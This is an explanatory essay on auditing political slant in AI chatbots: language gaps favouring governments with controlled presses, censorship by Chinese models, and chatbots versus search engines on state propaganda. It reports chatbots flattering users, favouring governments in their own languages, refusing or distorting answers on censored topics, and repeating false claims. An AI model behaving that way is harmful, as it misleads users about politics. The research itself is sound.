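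Researchers' questions might not resemble those that people really ask. The team repeated the test with 822 requests that Chinese-speaking users had sent to ChatGPT and 130 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites, all mentioning Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. All four models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. In a sample of political requests to ChatGPT, half asked it to write something, such as a school essay or a text for work, and 30% sought information or opinions. Much of the slant may therefore reach people who never used the chatbot, through documents that users present as their own.

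### The comparison across 37 countries

If state control of the press causes the gap, other countries with controlled presses should have one too. To test this, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that most text in the language would come from that country. They asked roughly 134 questions per country in that language and in English. They measured press freedom with the annual index from Reporters Without Borders, a group that campaigns for journalists.

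The less free a country's press, the more often judges found the national-language answer more favorable to its government and institutions than the English one. In the countries with the freest presses, the two Claude models showed almost no gap between languages, while the GPT models' answers tended to be slightly less favorable in the national language. The pattern held when the team used other measures of censorship and media freedom instead of the press index. It was much weaker for questions about named leaders, especially for the Claude models, which the team attributes to Claude's tendency to avoid judging political figures.

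This result is a correlation, as the team acknowledges. Press freedom tends to go with wealth and with the amount of independent text online, so its effect is hard to isolate. Turkmenistan and Tajikistan are among the least free countries, and their languages have little text on the web. A model that knows a language poorly might fall back on bland praise. The team reduced this problem by excluding languages that GPT-4o translated badly. It also asked about the United States and China in each of the 37 languages and generally found no similar relationship with press freedom, so the models were not just more flattering in the languages of less free countries. They did favour China somewhat more in those languages.

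The choice of languages also leaves out some of the countries where the question matters most. Arabic, Persian and Russian are each widely spoken in more than one country, and the 37 countries do not include Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Iran or Russia.

### Old models and new ones

The paper spent almost a year and a half in review. By the time it appeared in May 2026, companies had essentially retired the models it studied, as the team explained in Good Authority. The headline numbers therefore come from several generations of models.

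| Result | Models | When the team ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| Human judges chose the Chinese answer 75.3% of the time | GPT-3.5 | Answers from November 2023 |
| Model judges chose the Chinese answer 68.8–88.2% of the time | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus | March and May 2024 |
| Almost 80% more favourable after added training | Llama 2 | Training in 2024, scoring in January 2025 |
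| 3–10% of state phrases memorised | GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude models | January 2025 |
| Original comparison of 37 countries | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus | January and February 2025 |
| Correlation of −0.89 with press freedom | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and others | 2026 rerun |

The rerun covered the 37 countries, with China added as a reference point. A correlation of −1 would mean the countries fell exactly on a downward line, so −0.89 is a very close relationship for data of this kind. It measures how closely the countries follow a line, not how large the gaps are. After two years of general improvement, every newer model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the memorised phrases than the old ones had.

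The old and new results are not strictly comparable because the team changed its method. *Cross-National Audit*, its page on the rerun, explains that a panel of six models judged most of the new answers, while a single model had judged the old ones. The rerun also dropped any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%. Dropping refusals means the judges never have to rank a refusal against an essay, but it can hide the widest gaps between languages. If a model discusses a massacre in English but refuses to do so in the national language, that question is left out of the score.

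### Why English?

Waight and colleagues call English a "reasonable counterfactual" because it dominates training text and models seem to internally process other languages through it. On this reasoning, the English answer is roughly what a model would say without the extra influence of the national-language press.

The team worried that using English as the reference might create the pattern. English-language writers may be more sympathetic to free countries, which would make the national-language answers about those countries look harsh by comparison. The team therefore repeated the audit on 30% of the questions with two other reference languages. It chose Spanish as relatively neutral and Chinese as a hard test, because Chinese state media defend authoritarian governments elsewhere as well as their own. A reference more favorable to such governments should narrow the gap in countries with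 controlled presses. The pattern held with both languages, except for Claude 3 Sonnet with Chinese as the reference.

This is good evidence that the ranking of countries doesn't depend on using English as the reference, but weaker evidence that the reference is neutral. If models process Spanish through English, a slant in English text could carry over into the Spanish answers, and changing the reference language would not reveal it.

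The team would like to know how a model would answer if it had never learned from state-controlled media, but it can only measure how the model answers in English. A free press in Turkmenistan would have produced independent reporting in Turkmen, probably with more detail about local scandals than any foreign newspaper would print. In the countries with the freest presses, the GPT models were slightly harsher on the government in the national language than in English. If a free Turkmen press had the same effect, the right point of comparison for Turkmenistan would be somewhat below 50%, and the gap with English would understate the damage.

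Both counterfactuals concern a model trained on different text, rather than a person without the model. The gap of −2 in the invented country is useful to the developer because it shows that the model can give two facts in English that it omits in the national language. It is also useful to users who read English, since they can get those facts by asking again in English. But most of that country's television viewers can't read English, and without the chatbot they would have had only state television's two facts, so the gap doesn't mean the chatbot left them worse informed.

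### When a small gap hides a large slant

The size of the language gap can mislead in both directions. These invented cases use the same ten facts about the protest.

| Case | National-language answer | English answer | Language gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| A model slanted in both languages | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A developer who translates behind the scenes | 8 | 8 | 0 |
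| A model with better local knowledge in the national language | 9 | 7 | +2 |

A model can have a gap of zero whether its answers in both languages omit seven facts or two. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an example of the first case. It ranked as the most favourable to China in both languages, and the team's spot checks found official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy" in its English answers. Comparing such a model with other models in the same language exposes the slant. When Waight and colleagues compared the Chinese answers of an earlier model, DeepSeek-R1, with those of GPT-4o, the judges found DeepSeek's more favourable to China on 99% of the questions. GPT-4o is also an imperfect baseline, because its answers were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English.

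A developer could also close the gap without dealing with its cause, by translating every question into English, having the model answer in English and translating the answer back. Waight and colleagues warn that this would remove only a visible symptom of powerful institutions' influence on training text. They are right that any slant in English would remain, and that an auditor would no longer see a difference between the languages. Still, users in the invented country would get two more facts, so the change would not be purely cosmetic. But it might also discard whatever the model knew only from national-language text.

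Sometimes a user needs that knowledge. In a side study, Waight and colleagues asked three models at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses, using the main languages of 59 countries. The questions did not name a country, so the language was the only clue to where the child lived. The models gave the American schedule 65 to 78% of the time, and 51 to 69% of the time when the country's own schedule differed. They were more likely to give the local schedule when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country. For GPT-4o, the estimated rate rose from 8% for a country with 60% of the speakers to almost 17% for one with 98%. Parents in a country with a different schedule should want an answer that differs from the English one. A model with no language gap would give Japanese parents American advice.

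English answers are also slanted, and can favour the same governments. Tang (2026), in *Meta Oversight Board study*, reports on a test in which the quasi-independent board asked ten commercial models in English for political criticism, such as critical pamphlets, limericks and reasons to join a protest, as if from a user in Australia. The models were much more likely to criticise the governments of Chile, Japan or Britain than those of Cambodia, Saudi Arabia or Turkey. Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III but not against the king of Thailand. The board could not establish the cause, but suggested biased training data or companies' caution about legal risk. If English answers already favour restrictive governments, comparing them with national-language answers that do the same will show little or no gap.

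Judging answers against the model's English ones can also make an accurate national-language answer look like propaganda. English text about a country may come largely from its rivals' newspapers and be harsher than the facts justify.

### Other audits across languages

The gap for China also appears under a different method. In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, models rated world leaders and countries on a five-point scale. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek the questions in both English and Chinese, and ratings of Xi Jinping and China were higher in Chinese. They distinguish two possible causes, bias in the training data and guardrails (rules that limit what a model may produce).

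At least one audit found the opposite. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models scored Chinese entities lower in Chinese than in English, and Russian entities lower in Russian than in English, though both differences were small (0.29 and 0.17 standard deviations). Of the three languages, English also produced the largest departures from zero, which weakens the case for treating it as neutral. The conflict with Waight and colleagues may come from the difference in tasks, since scores for a wide range of named entities need not move with open answers about a country's rulers. The audit is still a good reason not to assume that answers in a national language always favour the home government.

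Some models show hardly any gap between languages. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), models answered questions from Swiss popular votes in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes, Claude on 93.8%, Llama on 58.3% and Mistral on 50.0%. Yes made up 17% of Mistral's answers in German and 82% in Romansh, but Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, so the Romansh figure is based on about 28 answers.

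GPT-5.4 was also among the models in the 2026 rerun by Waight's team, where its answers about China were more favorable in Chinese. That is compatible with the Swiss result. Switzerland has a free press in all its languages, so the theory of state influence predicts no systematic gap between them, and a yes or no on a ballot question leaves less room for slant than an essay about a ruling party. Swiss votes are therefore a much easier test, and a developer that used no other would get a reassuring result that may not hold for subjects like China.

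Other researchers have tried to measure language differences without making English the standard. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages how far they agreed with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine. The score is average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, so it can run from −100 to 100, and negative scores favour Ukraine. Scores were negative in every language, ranging from −70.49 in Ukrainian to −27.31 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic, with Russian at −44.97.

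Chupilkin then assigned each country the average balance across its official languages. Countries with less pro-Ukrainian balances tended to have publics with more favourable views of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors). Chupilkin suggests that information warfare may have shaped the training text, but did not trace any narrative through that text. The Sango result could also arise because the model handles Sango poorly and so may answer near the middle of the scale, which alone would pull the balance towards zero.

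A gap between languages also doesn't show which answers are more accurate. In the Ukrainian case, answers in Russian are 25.5 points less favourable to Ukraine than answers in Ukrainian, but either set could be closer to the evidence. Several of the statements concern motives or justification, and these may have no single correct score.

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) used each model's own arguments as the reference. For every combination of 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics, they had the model write passages for a position, against it and under neutral instructions, then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation in that placement and the choice of model for only 12%. The languages had almost no consistent lean across topics. Two languages that diverged on one topic could agree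 or swap places on another, so a developer cannot fix the problem with a single correction for a language such as Greek.

The systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between passages on the same topic, in the same language and from the same model, mostly because the requests were worded differently. This is a serious problem for the most popular way of illustrating the language gap, printing two answers side by side. Tang quotes ChatGPT replying in English that China is not generally considered a democracy, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The audits by Waight and colleagues show that this contrast is typical, but a reader could not have known that from one pair of answers.

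The method used by Amayuelas and colleagues has a weakness similar to that of the English comparison. If a model's arguments for and against the government are both timid, a timid neutral passage will still fall between them. All the models also worked from the same translated phrases, so the test can't fully separate the effect of a language from that of a particular translation.

An English-only audit can rank a developer's models wrongly for people who use them in other languages. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales, in English, Spanish and French. Depending on the language and the scale, four or five of the ten pairs of models ranked in the opposite order in Spanish or French from their order in English. Most of the models stayed in the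 same broad ideological region, so the reversals are between models with fairly similar scores. But a buyer who used English results to choose the less partisan of two models for a Spanish-language service could easily pick the wrong one.

An auditor can also score the national-language answers directly, without comparing them with English ones. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* does this for questions about Iran in Persian, one of the languages missing from the 37-country comparison. It scores a refusal 0, an answer that aligns with the state's narrative 1, a balanced answer 2 and an answer that challenges the state 3. People can still disagree about what counts as balanced, but if a model repeated the Iranian state's account in both Persian and English, its Persian answers would score 1, whereas an auditor comparing the two languages would see no problem.

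## Finding out what users would otherwise consult

When the baseline is the sources an AI displaces, the result depends heavily on who the user is and what they would have done instead. An evaluator doesn't need to know anything about the user to score an answer against a fixed standard or against the same model's answer in English.

Tappin, who argues for this baseline at length, begins with a study of flattery in *Science*, in which chatbots affirmed what users had done 49% more often than humans did on average. The humans were mostly anonymous Reddit users and advice columnists. Someone who wonders whether they treated a friend badly would more likely ask a spouse or another friend, who might flatter them just as much. Tappin accepts that the study was well designed for the comparison it made, but argues that it can't show whether flattering chatbots do more harm than the people users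 would normally confide in. Tappin applies the same reasoning to political information.

This reasoning seems sound, but it gives whoever chooses the alternative a lot of influence over the result. In the invented country, a developer could report a gain of four facts by assuming that all its users would otherwise have watched state television, while a critic could report a loss of three by assuming that they would all have read the exile site. Both could describe the chatbot accurately, so the baseline is only as reliable as the evidence on what users would really have done.

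### Replacing a source, adding one, or asking something new

That evidence is hard to get because nobody can record a choice that a user didn't make. What a user would otherwise consult also varies by question. A person who watches the news every evening may still use a search engine to find out when the polling station closes. Tappin adds that widespread chatbot use can change the options, since a friend you would have called may be unavailable because they are using a chatbot.

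Some users would have consulted nothing without the AI. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) suggests that chatbots absorb requests that would otherwise have gone to search engines, government websites or human helpers, "or nowhere at all". Unlike people who replace a source or add one, users who would have looked nowhere start with no facts, so any correct answer is a gain.

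Questions that people wouldn't have looked up without a chatbot can therefore make it look very good. But people presumably already looked up most of what they cared about, so these new questions may matter less to them. A wrong answer to a new question also leaves the user worse off, because they would otherwise have had no belief on the subject.

### Asking people

The cheapest way to estimate which sources chatbots displace is a survey. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* reports a UK AI Security Institute survey of 2,499 adults, conducted in the four days after the British general election of July 2024. When asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, 54% named television, 36% social media, 33% websites, 29% internet search, 28% radio and 27% newspapers. Only 9% named chatbots, yet 32% of chatbot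 users, or 13% of eligible voters, said they had used one to research politics or current affairs before the election. Some people evidently ask chatbots about politics without thinking of them as a source of political information.

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, provides more recent figures in *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) and *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). ThePrint's *Indians biggest consumers of AI-generated news & most comfortable with it* gives the institute's result for India, which ranks low for press freedom. *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, collects several election surveys.

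| Who | What they reported | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in six countries, 2025 | Using AI weekly to seek information of any kind | 24% | Reuters Institute |
| The same adults | Using AI weekly for news | 6% | Reuters Institute |
| Indian respondents, 2025 | Using chatbots weekly for news | 18% | ThePrint |
| Respondents worldwide, 2026 | Using chatbots weekly for news | 10% | Reuters Institute |
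| The same respondents | Relying on AI as their main source of news | 1% | Reuters Institute |
| US respondents, 2026 | Planning to research the midterm elections with AI | 9% | CSIS |

Surveys about news probably miss many of the political questions people ask chatbots, since someone who asks how a new benefit works is unlikely to describe that as following the news. Figures are also scarce where they would be most useful. CSIS notes how little data exists for the Global South. *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts* (Zhang, 2025) cites a finding that nearly half of Chinese college students had used a chatbot in the past month, but that figure covers use for any purpose, not only political questions.

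The percentages in the British list of sources would make poor weights in R. They add up to more than 200, so the average respondent used at least two sources, and the list doesn't show which of them a chatbot conversation replaced. The list also covers all adults, and chatbot users aren't typical of them. In the 2026 Reuters Institute survey, 18% of the most intensive news consumers used chatbots weekly for news, compared with 7% of people who get news just once a day. Use was also three times as common in the youngest age group as in the oldest.

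Most people who get news from chatbots seem to use them in addition to other sources. The most common use, reported by 42% of them, was asking a follow-up question, which usually means the user already had a story from somewhere else. Another use, reported by 33%, was asking how reliable a news source was. This use ranked high in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is not free, and people there who check the official news with a chatbot are still reading that news. But a third of users gave translation into their preferred language as a reason for using chatbots, and some of them may be getting reporting they could not otherwise have read.

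People's accounts of their own behaviour are unreliable, though. Across 27 countries, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and roughly four in ten of those users (4% of all respondents) said they always or often clicked through to the original source. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked American households' desktop browsing over ten months and found a visit to an outside website in only 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the browsing data cover every kind of question and people may check news more carefully than recipes. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that people overstate how often they check.

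### Reading the questions

Chat logs don't depend on users' memory. Zu used language models to classify users' messages in 4.30 million public conversations from 2023 to 2025, and found political content in 3.9% of the conversations. The share was 3.3% in the largest collection, WildChat, whose users agreed to the release of their conversations, and 18.7% among conversations that people chose to share by link. Zu defined "political" broadly, and human coders who checked a test sample judged that nearly a quarter of the messages the classifier had marked as political were not.

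Users asked for information or an explanation in 64.7% of the political messages, and expressed opinions or argued a point in 9.4%. In about a quarter, they asked the chatbot to draft a text or process a document. Television and newspapers are the wrong baseline for these drafting and document requests, because someone who needs help appealing a benefits decision would otherwise have asked a relative, paid an adviser or given up. Only 4.8% of political conversations in WildChat were about elections, compared with 18.7% about government services.

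WildChat also records roughly where users were. Political content appeared in 5.8% of conversations from sub-Saharan Africa and 2.3% of those from North America. It was slightly more common in countries rated not free (4.0%) than in free ones (3.1%), and in countries with a closed internet (3.9%) than in those with an open one (2.9%). Zu offers three possible explanations. People may turn to AI where other political information is scarce, censored or distrusted. They may have different problems to solve, such as understanding a nearby war. Or the people who can reach a chatbot in such places may be unusually political or technically skilled.

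Only the first of these would make state media or silence the likely alternative. If the last is right, many of these users would have found independent news anyway. The logs can't distinguish the two because they record the question but not the person's other sources. They probably also miss the most cautious users, since few people with reason to fear their government would agree to publish their political questions. Anyone who hides their location to reach a blocked service will show up under another country.

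### Following people across the web

Browsing records capture other sources, at least those online. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) uses data from 2019 to 2024 and finds that Americans who took up AI chatbots went on to visit more websites each week and, briefly, to use search engines more. In a smaller group of 308 people, with detailed browser tracking from 2025, sessions with a chatbot but no search engine were rare. The paper concludes that chatbots can complement search instead of replacing it.

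That is reasonable evidence against wholesale replacement, but we can learn little from it about any one question. The typical search session in the smaller group lasted nearly two hours. In that time, a person could easily look up the news on Google and ask ChatGPT for a recipe, and the researchers would count this as using the two together.

Shi and colleagues' data, which run to July 2025, show a later decline in searches. Among 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly, weekly searches rose by about nine in the first four weeks, compared with households that had not yet started. By weeks 20 to 30, they were down by about 14, or 39% of the earlier level. This decline may not mean that ChatGPT replaced searches, because households choose when to adopt it. They may do so at the start of a job hunt or a new project, when they need more information of every kind. Searches would then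 rise and later fall even if ChatGPT had replaced none of them.

To get around this, Shi and colleagues studied a change whose timing users did not choose. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI gave web search to people who used ChatGPT without an account. The researchers compared 945 such households with 429 that had used Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT. After the change, the ChatGPT households used ChatGPT more, but their conventional searches showed no detectable change overall. Those that had previously searched little made 3.7 fewer conventional searches a week, a 36% drop.

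The null result is weaker evidence than it looks. ChatGPT use rose by only 0.12 sessions a week, about one extra session every two months, which could hardly have produced a visible drop in searches when the margin of error was nearly four searches a week in either direction. The fall among light searchers is surprisingly large for such a small rise in use, at about 30 fewer searches for each extra session. People may have used ChatGPT's new search tool in place of other searches during conversations they would have had anyway, or the estimate may be partly noise.

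None of these figures isolates political information. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) comes closer, estimating that ChatGPT adoption lowers the share of household browsing that goes to search and news sites. That share can fall because people read less news or because they spend more time on other sites. Website totals are even harder to interpret. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Wikipedia's human page views fell by roughly 8% in 2025, and the foundation that runs it blamed both generative AI and social media.

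The bigger gap in these records is that they leave out whatever people do away from the browser. Television was the most common source of political information in Britain, and a browsing panel would not show that a viewer had stopped watching it. In a country where the state reaches people mainly through television, such a panel would miss the most important source.

### Taking access away

Experiments that change people's access avoid the problem that people choose whether and when to adopt a chatbot. Tappin points to social media research in which people give up a platform for a while or keep diaries of how they spend their time. A chatbot version could pay a random half of a group of users to stop for a month and have everyone keep a diary of their news sources, including television and conversation. If the half paid to stop watched more television than the other half, the difference would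 estimate how much television the chatbot had been displacing. Participants could also record each question they wanted to ask and what they did about it. The questions they dropped would show how often the alternative to the chatbot was consulting nothing.

Participants would have to give up other chatbots for the month too, or they would switch to one. Even then, the study would take place in a world where everyone else still had AI, websites had already lost readers to it, and participants knew they could soon go back. The results would be a good guide to what today's users would do if they lost their chatbot tomorrow, but a poorer guide to what they would be reading if chatbots had never existed.

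Giving access to randomly chosen non-users, as researchers in Beijing once did with uncensored internet, shows instead what new users stop consulting when they start using the service. This is closer to what a funder needs to know before paying for access. The people given access may differ from existing users, though, and some will never open the service.

### When the alternative is another chatbot

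Without a given chatbot, a growing number of people would use another AI. Many who think of themselves as searching already read AI summaries, which Google says reach 2.5 billion people a month. If ChatGPT disappeared, some of its users would get answers from Google's model instead.

Where a government blocks foreign models, the alternative may be a chatbot that the same government regulates. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. Molly Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, that technically skilled people can still access other tools but most people will use DeepSeek.

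In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu measured what such users would get. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics in 2023 and 2025, in up to 100 separate conversations per model. The questions came from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time.

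They also counted answers that missed the essential facts entirely. These made up about 22% of DeepSeek's responses and 6 to 10% of the GPT models' responses. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models. The Chinese models refused far less on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests they weren't simply worse at answering.

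Pan and Xu caution that their comparison can't prove that regulation caused the refusals. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the test that predates China's 2023 rules on generative AI, refused least, but it was also developed in academia. They also tested the models through a developers' interface, so they could have missed censorship that happens only in the apps. Reporters Without Borders' *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes some censorship of this kind. The group put more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics to DeepSeek, Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen. When it asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, several scientists' names appeared, but the whole answer vanished as the model began to write "Liu". Qwen called reports of camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation". Questions in English, French and Japanese produced almost identical results.

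Reporters Without Borders campaigns against censorship and gives examples instead of rates, so its test is better evidence of what these apps can do than of how often they do it. It also set its accounts' location to New York, so users in China might see different results.

These tests concentrate on subjects that the government suppresses, but most people's questions are more ordinary. Zhang gave identical prompts to three Chinese chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude. When asked how many people died in the Tiananmen Square protests, the Chinese chatbots refused to answer, while the American ones gave a range of estimates. When asked how the Communist Party had improved living standards, all five answered, and ChatGPT was also positive. A foreign model's advantage is therefore probably large on questions about repression and much smaller on the practical matters that dominate Zu's logs. It can be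 hard to tell which practical questions are sensitive, though. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because of nearby inscriptions praising Mao Zedong.

The same baseline can favour a censored chatbot. Zhang cites research reporting that Baidu and 360, two of China's most widely used search engines, are poor at finding current and accurate web content, especially government information. Someone who uses DeepSeek instead of Baidu to learn how to register a business may well be better informed, even though DeepSeek would refuse to discuss Tiananmen.

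Blocking a foreign model also affects who its early users are. Suppose the invented country's government blocks the foreign chatbot, and a domestic chatbot that gives one fact about the protest has replaced the search engine. For the public, 70% of whom watch television, R is 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.5, so the foreign chatbot's six facts would be a gain of 3.5. But people who can get around the block can usually reach the exile site the same way. If 60% of them would have read that site, R is 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 9 = 6, and the gain is zero.

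A survey of the chatbot's current users would therefore suggest that it adds nothing, even if they answered honestly. Pan and Xu make the related point that censorship hurts less informed people more. Politically informed people often ask a chatbot sensitive questions just to test it and learn little from the reply, while those who know less ask because they want the facts.

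## Comparing AI answers with search results and news outlets

Evaluators who know what people would have consulted without a chatbot still have to score those sources. In the invented country, the researcher could give state television a 2 and the search engine a 5 only by checking both against the same ten facts as the chatbot. Most real audits score only the AI, so readers have to guess how a search page or a news bulletin would have done on the same questions.

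A head-to-head audit puts the same questions to the AI and the alternatives, because a chatbot's failure rate depends heavily on the questions, and scores them by the same rule. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of websites that recirculate Kremlin stories, in 33% of answers. A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, gave four chatbots 13 prompts, including five from NewsGuard, and found that only 5% of 416 answers supported the false claims. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure prompts and for counting answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation. Neither figure shows what a person would have found by searching. Giving a search engine the same questions would show that, and their difficulty would affect both scores.

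### The NPR and NewsGuard test

NPR and NewsGuard ran such a comparison in July 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, with a fact-check of each. For each story, the researchers wrote a neutral question, such as whether the event happened, and a leading one that assumed it had. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, for example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine, so the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. Every chatbot that received this question rejected the premise.

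NewsGuard manually entered the 30 questions into the six chatbots most used in the United States: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. All six could search the web. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex, along with the AI summaries that the first three sometimes place above the links.

The reporters checked three things in each AI answer: whether it began by answering correctly or challenging the premise, whether it accurately analysed the claim or its source at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. They classed an answer that did all three as a debunk, one that did none as a complete failure, and the rest as muddled. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a similar result from a separate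 NewsGuard audit, in which ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China claims 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer. However, that audit compares one AI with another.

For the comparison with search, NPR counted an answer as a failure only if it did not challenge the false story at all. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than pages of search results, and AI summaries failed more often. Most of the summaries still debunked the stories. Google's usually did, Bing's usually did not, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The results for the three products are not fully comparable, because Google showed a summary for 27 of the 30 questions and Bing for fewer than half.

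### One answer against ten links

A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically. A search engine could return nine false links and one sound one for every question and have no failures, although a user who opened one link at random would be misled nine times out of ten. The order of the links did not affect the grade. The results also passed if one relevant link gave background on the monastery without repeating the claim, even if no link corrected it.

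The rule was lenient towards chatbots too, since a caveat anywhere in an answer could keep it from being counted as a complete failure. One question was whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in the country illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a fake video imitating the magazine. The answer did not mention until its sixth paragraph that Meta AI could not find official confirmation. NPR counted answers like this as neither debunks nor complete failures, but a user who stopped reading before the caveat would have believed the story.

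Whether this leniency helps search or the chatbots more depends on how people read. If they open one or two links but read a chatbot's whole answer, the rule overstates how well search performs, and the chatbots' real lead is larger than reported. If they compare several headlines on a results page but skim the chatbot's opening lines, the lead could shrink or disappear. A stricter test would compare the chatbot's opening sentences with the top link, and its whole answer with the top three links.

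The finding that AI summaries did worse than search is less secure. According to NPR, summaries seldom contain late caveats, so the leniency towards AI answers did little for them, while the leniency towards search pages raised search results a great deal. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. It has a point about the links, because one sound link was enough for a page of search results to pass, while a sound link beside a wrong summary did not count in the summary's favour. But a summary appears above everything else and states the falsehood in the search company's own product, so it seems reasonable to hold it to a higher standard than one link among ten.

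### Rare questions, all in English

Google also called the questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. That is probably true, since the chat logs Zu studied contained far more about government services than about elections, let alone foreign influence campaigns. But the search engines got the same questions, so the comparison still holds, though only for people who have come across a false story and want to check it. Someone who asks about a pension or a bus strike may do better with search.

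The sample is also effectively smaller than 30, because the questions cover only 15 stories and a well-debunked story makes both of its questions easy. The results are from one moment in July, and Microsoft has since stopped showing AI summaries for the failed questions that NPR shared with it. Rerunning the test with those questions would make Bing look better without showing that its other summaries had improved.

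The questions were all in English, and chatbots often treat a government more favorably in that government's own language. The stories were also propaganda aimed at other countries, where independent newsrooms could check them. In the invented country, the falsehood about an armed mob comes from the user's own government, and the local press can't contradict it. The test doesn't show whether the chatbots' lead over search would grow or vanish there.

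### What the answers cite

Chatbots usually list their sources, and counting sources is easier than measuring slant. NPR found that AI answers and search results linked to state-controlled and state-aligned sites at largely similar rates. It identified these sites from published databases of state media and of websites tied to Russia, so it may have missed covert sites run by other governments. NewsGuard found one such site in a Copilot answer about a Taiwanese petition. The site, AmigoNews.net, belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites that a French government watchdog says are run by employees of Chinese state media.

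*AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reports a much more alarming figure. In autumn 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about 180 questions on Gaza, Ukraine and Taiwan, ending each with an instruction to cite sources. State-aligned outlets appeared in 57% of the responses. About two-thirds of the questions were deliberately loaded towards one side, but the pattern did not depend on them. Al Jazeera, which the Qatari government largely funds, appeared in answers to 70% of the neutral questions about Gaza.

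The 57% figure has no equivalent for search. FDD looked up a few of its questions on Google and found none of the offending outlets in the first 100 results. But the examples it gives are questions for which a chatbot had already cited Pravda or Al Mayadeen, a Lebanese outlet close to Hezbollah, so Google could not have done worse than the chatbot on them. A fair comparison requires putting every question to both and including the cases where Google listed a state outlet and the chatbot did not, as NPR's did. Similarly, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found Russian state-attributed content in 18% of chatbot responses to 300 queries in five languages, but that figure by itself can't show whether switching from search to a chatbot exposes people to more of it.

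Much of FDD's count also depends on which sources it lists. Al Jazeera alone appeared 52% of the time, so an analyst who classed it as independent could get a much lower total. The list also includes Chinese embassies and the Chinese foreign ministry, but the ministry is a sensible source for one of the neutral questions, which asked for China's position on the war in Ukraine.

An AI answer can also cite an outlet without adopting its line. FDD accepts that the answers are often more balanced than the pages they cite. Leah Siskind, an AI researcher at the think tank, goes further in CyberScoop's *The quiet way AI normalizes foreign influence*, writing that the responses are often more nuanced than any single commentator or outlet. Siskind worries about users who click through to check. If her comparison with outlets is right, it favours the chatbots over many of the sources they displace,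 but FDD did not score any outlets to test it.

FDD attributes the pattern to paywalls and blocking. It cites a finding that 71% of major news sites block AI systems from retrieving their pages, while state media sites are open to everyone. Paywalls also affect people who use search engines. A results page that lists a paywalled newspaper investigation above a state agency's free article looks good, but a user without a subscription may end up reading the state agency's article.

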